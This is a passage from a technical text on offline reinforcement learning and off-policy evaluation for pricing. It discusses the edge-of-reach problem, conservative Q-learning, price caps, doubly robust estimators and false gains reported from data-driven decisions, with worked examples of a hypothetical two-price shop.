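Some failures that look like model exploitation have another cause. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the training unchanged. Even with no model errors to exploit, the score of a leading penalty method fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one hopping-robot dataset and to below 8 on each of three walking-robot datasets. Its scores on a running robot fell much less. The result applies to every method that penalises only the model's uncertainty, because all such penalties are zero when the model is perfect.

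The cause was the common practice, mentioned earlier, of starting short simulated episodes from logged situations. Training estimates the value of a price by adding the simulated reward to the estimated value of the next situation:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)).

Suppose a hotel's log never shows fewer than 60 rooms left a week or more before arrival. Each simulated episode lasts three days, and the hotel can sell at most ten rooms a day. An episode can reach 30 rooms left with a week to go, but only on its last day. Training uses the estimated value of that situation to judge the prices that led to it, but never simulates what happens next, so nothing corrects the estimate if it is too high. The policy may then learn to sell rooms too cheaply to reach that situation.

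Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a simple two-dimensional world with known dynamics. Correcting the values of only the situations at the edge of reach, 0.4% of those sampled, fixed the training. They also found that the model's rewards were not the source of the overestimate on the robot benchmark, because simulated rewards stayed below 10, while the estimated values would have required rewards of around 100 million.

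Their remedy is to train several value estimates and use the lowest one for the next situation. The estimates tend to disagree about situations whose values are never updated in training, so using the lowest is cautious there. With this change, the hopping robot scored 107.2 under the true dynamics and 110.1 with the learned model.

A firm can look for the same problem by running its trained policy in the simulator until the end of the season. If the policy earns far less there than its value estimates, those estimates are wrong, and a better demand model will not fix them. A hotel or airline can avoid the problem by simulating every episode through to the arrival or departure date, when no future value is left to estimate. The two-price shop does not have this problem because its periods are independent.

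Errors in the simulator still matter despite this result. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models of the main benchmark robots are unusually accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. Where the simulator is also wrong, they suggest combining their remedy with a penalty for the simulator's uncertainty.

### Training over long horizons without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether pessimism is necessary. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the world. Each simulated episode uses one model throughout, and the policy, which has a memory, learns to maximise its average reward across all the models. Because the policy has no advance information about which model an episode uses, it can learn to try an unfamiliar action, observe the result and adapt.

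In a small experiment, a policy chooses between two actions for 100 turns. The log contains only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. A policy trained with a strong enough penalty on uncertainty always repeats the logged action. NEUBAY's policy briefly tries the other action and then keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little if the other action is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

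For a shop, this means charging a new price for a few days and returning to the old one if sales are poor. It works only if at least one of the models predicts that the new price will do badly. The two-price shop's four curves predict revenue of 588 to 756 at a price of 14, and all of them predict less at 10. A policy with memory would first try 30, which has the highest average simulated revenue and would reveal which curve is right. In the real market the shop would sell nothing at 30, as the straight line predicts, so the policy would move to 14, the best price under that line. The shop would then sell 18 units where the line predicts 42. No simulated episode showed such a result, so training gives the policy no reason to go back to 10.

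Without a penalty, the policy needs another protection against inflated value estimates, and NEUBAY gets it from long episodes. When an episode lasts H steps, the estimate for its first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ × Q,

where Q is the estimated value of the final situation. If γ is 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and less than 0.01 after 500. NEUBAY ends an episode only when disagreement between the models exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the log, and its episodes often run for hundreds of steps. It still relies on disagreement to decide when to stop, so models that share an error would mislead it too.

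NEUBAY's results are competitive on the main benchmark and weaker on the others. The table compares its average scores with those of the best method that combines a learned model with built-in pessimism.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, robot movement | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, robot movement with narrower data | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
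| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets. It needed long episodes to perform well. When it ended episodes at the 90th percentile of logged disagreement instead of the maximum, its D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Adding a penalty made little difference to the average at low strengths, but the two highest strengths lowered it to 73.1 and 57.4. The penalty's effect varied widely between datasets, and on one hopping-robot dataset it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

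NEUBAY was among the best methods on only three of the 15 datasets where the logged behaviour was reasonably good but coverage was narrow. These weakest results matter most for pricing because many pricing logs fit that description. A firm that has charged a few sensible prices has earned acceptable revenue but learned little about other prices. The experiment with two actions supports dropping pessimism when the logged action is poor, but the firm cannot tell from its log whether its current prices are poor.

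### From robots to prices

Robot benchmarks are good evidence about the training methods. The edge-of-reach problem results from how training updates value estimates, so it can affect a pricing policy that learns from short episodes. A penalty that is too weak or too strong should also do harm in pricing, since the shop's arithmetic leads to the same trade-off. The benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of how well these methods would set prices.

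Researchers tune methods that penalise uncertainty with access to the true environment. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by the policy's final score in that environment, and say this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. A firm that did the same would be experimenting on its customers, so it would no longer be learning from logged data alone.

Robots can also collect new data easily. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small balancing robot whose learned policy substantially outperformed a standard controller after 11 minutes of real driving. The robot alternated between driving and retraining, so each new policy's mistakes became data for the next model. A shop that changes its price weekly could correct its model this way about 50 times a year.

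The most serious difference is that pricing logs can mislead every model in the same way. In the earlier log, the manager charged 10 mainly on busy days, so sales appeared to rise with price. Straight lines fitted to a long log like this all have nearly the same upward slope, so the copies agree and the penalty is close to zero. Disagreement between the copies cannot reveal an influence on demand that nobody recorded. An ensemble fitted to the ordinary grocery records of Bray and colleagues could likewise have agreed on an elasticity far from the experimental one.

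Direct evidence from pricing is limited. In Bian and colleagues' simulated markets, the three general methods that penalise or avoid poorly recorded actions kept to logged prices and usually earned less than the regret rule. In the two-price shop, however, the same caution would have led to the best price.

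## Limiting how far the policy may move from past prices

A firm can also leave the simulator unchanged and restrict the policy. Errors in predicted demand do no harm at prices the policy is not allowed to charge. But the restriction applies to good and bad untried prices alike, so it may also rule out the best price.

### Price caps

In the two-price example, the policy may charge up to 30, and the wrong extrapolation rule can cost the shop 540 per period. If the shop lowers the cap to 12, simulated revenue is still rising at that price under all four rules (576 with the straight line and 648 with the flat rule), so the policy learns to charge 12 in every case. The shop then earns 432, and its loss falls to 108.

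The extrapolation rule no longer matters, but the policy chooses the highest price allowed, so the cap now determines the price. Any other cap between 10 and 14 has the same effect.

| Cap and price chosen | Sales needed to earn 540 | True sales | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.0 | 54 | 540 |
| 11 | 49.1 | 45 | 495 |
| 12 | 45.0 | 36 | 432 |
| 14 | 38.6 | 18 | 252 |

A cap limits the loss only if demand falls gradually. At a price of 12, the shop would have lost all 540 if nobody had bought, or gained 108 if demand had stayed flat up to that price. Allowing 12 therefore relies on an assumption about demand just beyond the logged prices.

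Firms also limit prices so that their staff will trust them. Ikeda, Nishimura and Umetani (2024), in *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization*, note that the people responsible for prices find it hard to trust suggestions far from their past prices. *AIGP* (2026) describes an e-commerce pricing system, trained on logged data, that also uses business rules to restrict each price adjustment.

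### Estimating the bounds from data

Staff change prices by different amounts in different situations, which a single fixed range doesn't reflect. Ikeda and colleagues at the Japanese company Recruit therefore estimate a range for each product's next profit margin, given its current one. Their simplest method uses quantiles to exclude the most extreme margins that followed in the past. They then smooth the upper and lower limits so that both rise with the current margin. They judged the ranges by how well they matched past pricing, not by the revenue they would produce.

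Inokuma and colleagues choose the range for revenue instead. Their bootstrap method takes three steps.

1. Draw 100 random samples from the log, each as large as the log itself, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a linear demand model to each sample and find the most profitable prices under it.
3. For each product, set the range to the average of its 100 best prices, plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations.

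Their second method searches over possible ranges and scores each one by cross-validated revenue. It also limits the total width of the ranges.

The tests of both methods used artificial shops with five or ten products, where demand for each product was linear in all the prices. The logs had 300 or 1,000 records. Logged prices varied around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and new prices had to lie between 0.5 and 1.1. With five products, the cross-validation method narrowed the price ranges while keeping revenue high. The bootstrap did too, except when the log was short and very noisy. Narrowing the quantile ranges reduced revenue because they began to exclude the best price.

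The order reversed with ten products and noisy demand. On the short log, quantile ranges earned the most at the two higher noise levels, and narrowing them raised revenue. With 1,000 records, they earned slightly more than the other methods only at the highest noise level. Inokuma and colleagues conclude that their methods suit problems with few products and little noise, and that simpler quantile ranges may be better in difficult cases.

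For products with poor forecasts, the bootstrap gives a wider price range because the best price varies more from sample to sample. Cross-validation gives these products a narrower range, which is safer against model exploitation.

Neither method protects against a lack of data at some prices. In these tests, the permitted prices were all within three standard deviations of the logged average. In the two-price shop, every bootstrap sample gives a best price of 14, so the estimated range shrinks to 14 alone and excludes the true best price of 10. Cross-validated revenue, as shown earlier, also favours 14. Quantile ranges would keep the shop between 8 and 10, because they depend on the prices it charged, not on the demand model.

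### A penalty on unusual actions

In *Virtual-Taobao*, an early commercial example, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator of customers using Taobao's search engine and trained a policy in it to rank products. The action was a list of numbers that set the ranking, and the reward was 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. They noticed that the simulator was most accurate for policies similar to the old policy, and that a powerful training method could produce a policy that did well in the simulator but badly on the real site.

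They assumed that a firm often cannot recover its old policy, so it cannot measure how far a new one has moved. But most past actions were small, so they penalised large ones by changing the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)),

where ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is a threshold that most past actions stay below, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, so an action of size 0.51 kept two-thirds of its reward.

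In live tests, the policy trained with this penalty always produced more sales than the one trained without it, in both value and number of items. This is direct evidence that limiting a policy can reduce model exploitation in a real market. The policy also raised revenue by more than 2% compared with two methods that imitated past successful rankings, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

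Shi and colleagues also tested their policies in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy trained in their simulator lost its advantage over random ranking more slowly than one trained in a simulator that copied customers' past choices. After a month, the second policy did worse than random ranking.

Taobao's log was unusually informative, because Shi and colleagues had collected about 400 million records under a random ranking policy. If the two-price shop applies their formula with its highest logged price, 10, as the threshold, any ρ above 0.1 keeps the policy at 10 under all four extrapolation rules, so ρ = 1 would act as a strict cap. The formula also fails for rewards that can be negative. Dividing a loss by a number above 1 makes it smaller, so an unusual price that loses money would look better than it should.

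### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Some methods apply the restriction while learning directly from the log, without a simulator. They build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total revenue from charging a in situation s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. For each logged record, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded revenue, s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over all permitted prices a′. If the firm has never charged some of those prices in s′, the maximum tends to pick whichever guess is too high, and later updates pass the error back to earlier situations.

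*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated this on a simulated hopping robot. Two copies of the same program were trained on the same records, which one copy produced by controlling the robot. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that overrates an action tries it and learns from the result, but a program that learns only from existing records never gets this correction.

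Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over prices logged in situation s′. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the old one from any logged situation, if the log contains complete sequences and each action always has the same result. Demand does not meet the second condition. If a firm has quoted a price only once and the customer happened to accept, the log shows a 100% acceptance rate.

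Versions for a fixed list of prices therefore also exclude rarely charged prices. As Rawat explains, the firm estimates how often the old policy charged each price in a situation, and permits only those at least τ times as common as the most common one. If a shop charged 8 on 60% of days, 10 on 35% and 12 on 5%, a τ of 0.3 permits only prices charged on at least 18% of days, which excludes 12. A firm with a simulator can apply the same rule to the prices its policy may try there. Rawat notes that the method can never find a better price that the firm has not charged, however long the log.

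### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, permit every price but lower the estimated value of prices that are rare in the log. Training minimises

α × ( E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ × E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ],

where each average E is over the log and the target is the one that Q-learning uses. The last term is the ordinary prediction error. The first, a smooth version of the maximum, pushes down whichever prices have the highest estimates. The second pushes the logged prices back up. A price that looks valuable but is missing from the log therefore gets the push down without the push up. The weight α sets how strong this effect is.

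For a basic version of the method, Kumar and colleagues prove that training is equivalent to maximising the revenue implied by the log, minus a penalty for departing from the old policy. In each situation, the penalty is α/(1 − γ) times

D = Σₐ π(a | s) × ( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1 ),

where π is the new policy and π_b the old one. D is zero for a policy that copies the old one. For a policy that always charges the same price, D is 1 divided by that price's past share, minus 1. It is therefore 1 for a price charged half the time, 99 for one charged 1% of the time, and infinite for one never charged.

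In theory, even a tiny α excludes prices missing from the data and barely restricts the choice among well-recorded ones. Neural networks don't follow the theory exactly. When Khraishi and Okhrati set α close to zero on their car-loan data, the interest rates moved far from past ones and the program failed to learn a useful policy. Estimated profit rose sharply as they increased α.

With a large enough α, the method guarantees only that its average estimate over the prices the policy chooses does not exceed their true average value. It may still overestimate the value of a price that appears often in the logs.

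### Interest rates on car loans

Khraishi and Okhrati provide the most direct comparison with ordinary price optimisation. The table compares conservative Q-learning with profit-based pricing, the method described earlier that picks the best rate under a fitted demand model. The figures are percentages of the best possible return in five artificial markets.

| How applicants respond to the rate | Old rates | Profit-based pricing | Conservative Q-learning |
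|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as the fitted model assumes | 74.5 | 99.8 | 90.7 |
| Logistic, but sensitivity depends on the applicant's details | 72.6 | 95.2 | 87.2 |
| Differently in each customer segment | 57.4 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Differently after the training period | 88.1 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| As predicted by a neural network | 76.9 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

Profit-based pricing is almost perfect when its model is right, and it leads conservative Q-learning by 8 to 9 points in the first two markets. Conservative Q-learning leads in the last three, but by only 0.9 to 2.7 points. Its results vary less from market to market, but its average over the five is lower, at 88.0 against 90.5. On these figures, a firm would have reason to prefer conservative Q-learning only if it thought its demand model was fairly likely to be badly wrong.

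Conservative Q-learning falls furthest short of the best result when the best rates are far from the old ones. In the first market, the nearly optimal profit-based rates differed from the old rates by 24% on average, but conservative Q-learning moved them by only 16%. It still captured about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

On the real applications, conservative Q-learning lowered the average rate from 6.8% to 5.9%. The logistic model predicted 21% more profit than under the old rates. Estimates from the alternative models ranged from 5% to 24%, compared with −7% to 34% for profit-based pricing. The average estimates for the two methods were nearly the same, at 13% and 12.6%. Smaller price changes made the forecast less dependent on the choice of demand model, though nobody offered these rates to customers either.

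### Bids for advertising space

Live evidence comes from a related problem at Meta, where software bids in advertising auctions on behalf of advertisers. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used conservative Q-learning to adjust a couple of dozen numbers in the existing bidding formula, so the new policy could differ from the old one only in ways the formula allowed.

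They first varied α in a bidding simulator that Meta had built for testing new policies. When α was small, performance rose and fell abruptly during training. With α at 1, the policy hardly changed. With α at 0.1, it improved steadily, and after 400,000 training steps it stayed more than 0.5% ahead of the old policy. A firm without a reliable test cannot tell which point in training produced the best policy, so if performance swings widely, it may deploy a bad one by chance.

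Korenkevych and colleagues then trained with α at 0.1 on records of about 200,000 real campaigns. In two week-long A/B tests, each covering some 50 billion advertisement views, the new policy improved the main performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%, both statistically significant. While collecting the training data, Meta had added random variation to its bids, with a standard deviation of about 5%, so that the log would contain bids slightly above and below the usual ones. This variation reduced performance by about 0.5% on a fraction of traffic. The live tests did not include other values of α, so they don't show whether a looser limit would have improved performance more.

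### When past prices were poor

How well a limit based on past prices works depends on how good those prices were. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes density constraints, which keep the new policy's distribution of actions close to the old policy's, from support constraints, which require only that each chosen action occur in the log. If the old policy was poor, a density constraint can keep the new policy from improving much, even if the log contains the best action.

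The penalty D has this effect in the two-price shop. Suppose α is 30 and the shop used to charge 8 and 10 equally often, earning 510 on average. The best policy under the penalty charges 10 on 75% of days and earns 525. If the shop had instead charged 10 on only 10% of days, earning 486, the best policy would charge 10 on 19% of days and earn 491. The penalty holds the policy back even though the shop can tell beyond doubt from either log that 10 earns 540. An α of 3 or less would let the shop always charge 10 in both cases. Kumar and colleagues likewise find that the α their guarantee requires shrinks as the log grows.

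A support constraint avoids this problem only if its threshold is low enough. If the shop charged 8 on 90% of days, a τ of 0.3 excludes 10 as too rare. The shop would then always charge 8 and earn 480, less than under its old policy.

Conservative Q-learning looks more promising on mixed logs in robot tests. It scored 110.5 on records that combined random and expert control of a hopping robot, while the methods that explicitly kept the policy close to the old one scored at most 11.1. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* compares a cautious and an ordinary version of the same method on simulated logs. The cautious version did better when past decisions were nearly optimal. When they were uniformly random, it fell behind at first and later caught up. There is less need for caution with random decisions because they cover every option, though they may earn little.

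The worst case is a log with few prices, all of them poor. Suppose the two-price shop had charged only 4 and 5, and that demand followed the line 84 − 3p up to a price of 10. It would have earned at most 345, and both constraints would keep it from earning more. A cap 20% above the highest past price allows 6, which earns 396. With a cap of 12, the policy charges 12, which is too high but earns 432. With no effective cap, it charges 14 and earns 252. The loose cap of 12 is the best of these options for this shop, but a shop already charging the best price would lose 108 by adopting it. In Bian and colleagues' simulations, minimax regret, which can choose unobserved prices, also had its clearest lead on this kind of log.

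*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that too much conservatism may suppress behaviour the policy needs in order to adapt after deployment. It also gives the opposing view that caution should come first, because value estimates are prone to error and mistakes can have serious consequences. The risk of too much conservatism matters more for a firm that will keep experimenting than for one that will fix its prices for a year.

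### Choosing the limit

To set a price cap, the firm can first calculate how many units it must sell at a higher price to earn as much as it does now. The two-price shop earns 540 at a price of 10. To earn the same at 12, it must sell 45 units, so its sales can fall by at most 17%. In the log, a 25% price rise from 8 to 10 reduced sales by only 10%, which makes 12 look safe, but sales at 12 actually fall by a third. The calculation makes explicit the firm's assumption that sales will fall by no more than 17%, but evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the log.

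The firm should also retrain the policy under several caps. If the chosen price rises with every increase in the cap, the simulator provides no basis for stopping at any of them, and the firm is effectively setting the price by choosing the cap. A price below the cap can still be unsafe, as with the price of 14 chosen using the straight line under a cap of 30. If the logged data differ between situations, the cap should too. The online shop described earlier would need a lower cap for new customers than for returning ones.

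Penalty weights are harder to set because they have no direct meaning in prices. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes the same trade-off as the bidding study and proposes a method that adjusts both the form and the strength of the constraint during training. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to remove the need to tune the constraint by hand for each dataset. Such methods can adapt to the log but cannot determine demand at prices it doesn't cover. Khraishi and Okhrati's program also adjusted α automatically, but they still had to choose a threshold that influenced the result. A firm can make the choice more concrete by training with several weights and comparing the percentage by which each policy changes past prices.

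Even a strict limit does not help if the log is misleading about demand at the prices it contains. In the sweatshirt example, every method in this section would allow both of the shop's prices, but no one could tell from the log which one earned more.

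## Estimating the policy's revenue before deployment

A policy's simulated revenue is a poor guide to what it will earn once deployed, because training favours prices whose revenue the simulator overestimates. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under the behaviour policy to estimate what the trained policy would earn in its place. It can correct the simulator's errors at prices the firm has charged at least occasionally, but its estimates for prices the firm has never charged still depend on a model.

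### Three estimators

Suppose the log has n records, each with a situation sᵢ, a price aᵢ and the revenue rᵢ that followed. The direct method ignores the recorded revenue and takes its figures from a model. If r̂(s, a) is the revenue the model predicts for price a in situation s, the estimate for a policy π is

V_direct = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) × r̂(sᵢ, a).

Importance weighting uses the recorded revenue and no demand model. It gives each record a weight, which is how often the new policy would charge that price in that situation, divided by how often the old one did:

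V_weighted = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ).

In *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026) apply both methods to insurance premiums. They note that the second needs overlap, meaning that the old policy must sometimes have charged each price the new one would charge.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors:

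V_double = V_direct + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)).

This estimate is correct on average, at least in a long log, if there is overlap and either the model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. The firm should compute it on records it did not use to train the policy or fit the model.

All three estimators also assume that the old prices did not depend on unrecorded causes of demand. In the earlier log where the manager charged 10 mainly on busy days, average sales at 10 were 66 units. A model that reproduces the logged averages predicts revenue of 660 for a policy that always charges 10, as do the other two estimators, but the policy would earn 540.

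### Estimates for a price of 14

In the two-price example, a policy trained on the straight line charges 14 and earns a true revenue of 252. The direct method estimates 588. Importance weighting gives every record a weight of zero because the policy never charges 8 or 10. Its estimate is therefore zero, which reflects the lack of matching data and is not evidence that the price earns nothing. The doubly robust estimator also gives 588, because it has no matching records with which to correct the model.

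Now suppose the shop had charged 14 in a random 1% of 10,000 periods, and 8 or 10 equally often in the rest. Suppose also that sales vary as random arrivals do. Each of the 100 records at 14 gets a weight of 100, and the other 9,900 get zero. A straight line refitted to all the records predicts 37 units at 14.

| Estimator | No periods at 14 | 100 periods at 14 | Standard error with 100 periods |
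|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, straight line | 588 | 518 | 4 |
| Importance weighting | 0 | 252 | 26 |
| Doubly robust | 588 | 252 | 27 |
| True revenue | 252 | 252 | |

The direct method has by far the smallest standard error, but its estimate is off by 266. The few records at 14 barely move the fitted line, and a straight line cannot bend at 10 no matter how many records there are. The other two estimators are right on average, but both depend on just 100 of the 10,000 observations.

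Most of their standard error comes from chance variation in the number of periods at 14, which could easily be 90 or 110. Dividing by the total weight instead of n removes this variation. The estimate is then the average revenue in the periods at 14, with a standard error of about 6. The doubly robust estimator would be equally precise if its model predicted revenue at 14 correctly.

A hundred observations are enough to distinguish revenue of 252 from the 540 that the shop earns at a price of 10. But if the policy charged 14 only in a situation that makes up 5% of periods, the estimate for that situation would be based on about five observations.

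When today's price affects tomorrow's situation, the estimator must multiply the weights across periods. If a hotel chose between two prices by coin toss, a policy that always charges the higher price will match, on average, only one in 1,024 logged ten-period sequences.

### When support is missing

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that importance weighting in effect values unsupported actions at zero, so it understates a policy's average reward by exactly what the policy would earn from them. The estimate is therefore too low when those actions have positive rewards and too high when they have negative ones. If the two-price shop has fixed costs of 600 per period, it loses 120 at a price of 8 and 60 at 10. Importance weighting then estimates a profit of zero at 14, which looks like the best price, although the shop would lose 348.

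A policy's support divergence is the share of its decisions that fall outside the support. A firm can estimate it as 1 minus the average weight, using only the probability of each price it charged. The online shop in the section on coverage had quoted 60% of returning customers a price of 30, but had never quoted that price to new customers. For a policy that quotes 30 to everyone, the 3,000 records at that price each have a weight of 1/0.6 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the average over all 10,000 records is 0.5. Half of the policy's decisions therefore fall outside the support. In a short log, an average somewhat below 1 may be due to chance.

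Sachdeva and colleagues propose three remedies.

1. Restrict the actions. The policy may choose only actions that the old policy could have taken in that situation.
2. Extrapolate the rewards. The firm fills in a value for each unsupported action, either the lowest possible reward or a regression model's prediction. The doubly robust estimator does the latter automatically.
3. Restrict the policies. The firm considers only policies whose support divergence is below a chosen limit.

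In the two-price shop, the first remedy lets the policy charge only 8 or 10. The second values a price of 14 at zero if it uses the lowest possible reward, and at 588 if it uses the straight line. The third, with a limit of 10%, lets the policy charge unlogged prices in up to one period out of ten. This could reduce average revenue by at most 54 per period compared with always charging 10.

The researchers tested the remedies on artificial logs made from an image-recognition dataset and a credit-card dataset. Restricting the actions did poorly. The doubly robust method did well on both datasets, as did restricting the policies. The doubly robust method became much less accurate when the researchers withheld inputs from the regression model. Restricting the policies did not depend on that model, and they recommend it, especially when the regression model may be wrong. The experiments had no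 equivalent of a price far above all past ones, so they don't show how well regression would extrapolate a demand curve.

*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that such remedies cannot handle entirely new actions, or an old policy that always took the same action in a given situation. Many pricing rules always set the same price in a given situation. The paper adds data from other domains, which in pricing might mean other shops or countries.

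Günther and colleagues extend importance weighting to new prices by assuming that expected revenue follows a chosen formula in the price. Their estimator combines records at nearby prices, which reduces noise, and is correct on average if the formula is correct. They tested it on synthetic travel insurance data. The simplest formula is a straight line. The two-price shop earns 480 at a price of 8 and 540 at 10, so a straight line predicts 660 at 14, which is even further from the true revenue than the simulator's 588.

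### False gains from accurate models

Published studies usually estimate a gain with the direct method. For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, optimise a decision with it and report the improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, then read those and kept 55.

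Of the 55 papers, 53 estimated the improvement with a model, and 35 of those had used the same model to choose the decision. Revenue management was the largest field, with 24 papers. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Only four papers trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The survey shows how common the practice is in one journal, but not how many reported gains are false.

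Bastani and colleagues then give two examples in which the estimated gain is false even though the model is accurate and the policy is evaluated on separate data. In the first, the model has the wrong shape. Applied to pricing, suppose a firm has set prices uniformly at random between 0 and 1. True revenue rises linearly from 0 at a price of 0 to 100 at a price of 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at a price of 1. The firm fits a straight line through the origin, and the line's typical error is only 5.8. The line is highest at a price of 1, where it predicts revenue of 99.5 but true revenue is 0. Fitting a second model to new data would produce the same line, so it would confirm the false gain.

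This log has records across the whole range, but the line fails in the top 1%, which has too few records to affect its average error much. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single input, but argue that models with many inputs have far more room for small regions of large error.

In the second construction, the model has the right form. Suppose a firm charges a few randomly chosen customers a different price and everyone else its usual price. Profit from a customer, measured relative to the average, is b × x at either price, where x is a customer characteristic that averages zero. The model has one term for x and another that equals x at the usual price and zero at the other. Since nearly all the records are at the usual price, the two terms are almost identical in the log, and the data determine little more than the sum of their coefficients.

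The firm uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and therefore splits b evenly between the two terms. At the rare price, the model predicts bx/2 instead of bx. For customers with a negative x, this makes the rare price look better than the usual one. The firm assigns the rare price to those customers and expects an average gain of about 0.2b, although the true gain is zero. A model trained on a separate sample splits b the same way, so it predicts the same gain.

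The result holds only if the penalty is strong relative to the amount of data at the rare price. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that with enough data, a model of the right form loses this bias. In both constructions, importance weighting on held-out records would be right on average, though the second log would contain few records at the rare price.

### The refugee-matching dispute

Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to American cities to test whether such errors matter in a realistic problem. Earlier studies had estimated that algorithmic assignment would raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the city, but not on how well the two matched. Because every city was filled to capacity, no assignment could achieve higher expected employment than a random one.

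Three kinds of model were trained on 33,000 artificial refugees, and each was used to assign 1,000 more to 43 cities. Gradient-boosted trees, the method of one of the earlier studies, gave estimated gains of about 60%. The other two kinds gave smaller false gains. Evaluating the assignment with models fitted to resampled data removed most of the false gain for one kind, reduced it for the boosted trees and did not reduce it for the third. Importance weighting gave the right estimate on average but was too noisy to be useful.

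Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), including several researchers from that earlier study, checked its results on real records in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They could use importance weighting because a resettlement agency had assigned refugees almost at random. The table shows estimated gains in the employment rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

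| Estimator | Original data and models | Newer data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues find no sign that the direct method exaggerated the gains. They suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the average and so may have understated the differences between cities. Most of their other variants gave statistically significant gains, but the intervals in the table are wide enough to include both the gain originally claimed and almost no gain. The two papers are compatible, since the simulation shows that the direct method can estimate a large gain where none exists, and the real data suggest that it did not do so here. A pricing firm can seldom run the same check, because few firms have set their prices almost at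 random.

### Cross-validated revenue

Cross-validated revenue is the revenue that a model fitted to one part of the log predicts for prices chosen with a model fitted to the rest. Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki (2018), in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, work out when this removes the optimizer's curse. They split the log into several parts, hold out each in turn and average the results.

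In the earlier example of ten prices that all earn 540, the shop expected 571 from the price that looked best. Cross-validation would give 540 on average, because the noise in the records used to choose the price is independent of the noise in the records used to evaluate it.

Ito and colleagues prove that this works under two conditions. The model's parameter estimates must be right on average, and revenue must be a linear function of those parameters (plus a constant). Linear demand estimated by ordinary least squares meets both if true demand is linear and prices are unrelated to unrecorded influences on demand. Constant-elasticity demand fails the second condition because the elasticity is an exponent. Ridge regression and boosted trees generally fail the first because, by design, they pull estimates towards simpler answers.

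Even when the conditions hold, the revenue estimate is somewhat too low because it is based on prices chosen with only part of the data, while the firm will use prices chosen with all of it. In simulations of up to about 60 products, the underestimate grew with the number of products.

Ito and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which adds noise and measures how much the optimism grows. Let v be the highest revenue under the fitted model. Let v_h be the average highest revenue under models whose parameter errors are larger by a factor of 1 + h. The corrected estimate is

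v − (v_h − v) / h.

One study applied this correction to almost three years of sales data for 50 beers at a Tokyo supermarket. Actual gross profit was 106,348 yen. The fitted model predicted 490,502 yen at its optimized prices, 361% above the actual figure, and the correction reduced that estimate to 124,477 yen, 17% above it. The lower estimate is more plausible, but the true gain is unknown because nobody charged those prices.

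Neither method corrects an error shared by all parts of the log. As shown earlier, cross-validated revenue for the two-price shop at a price of 14 is still 588. Adding noise doesn't help either, because the shop's long log leaves almost no parameter error to enlarge.

### Ranking six policies from three logs

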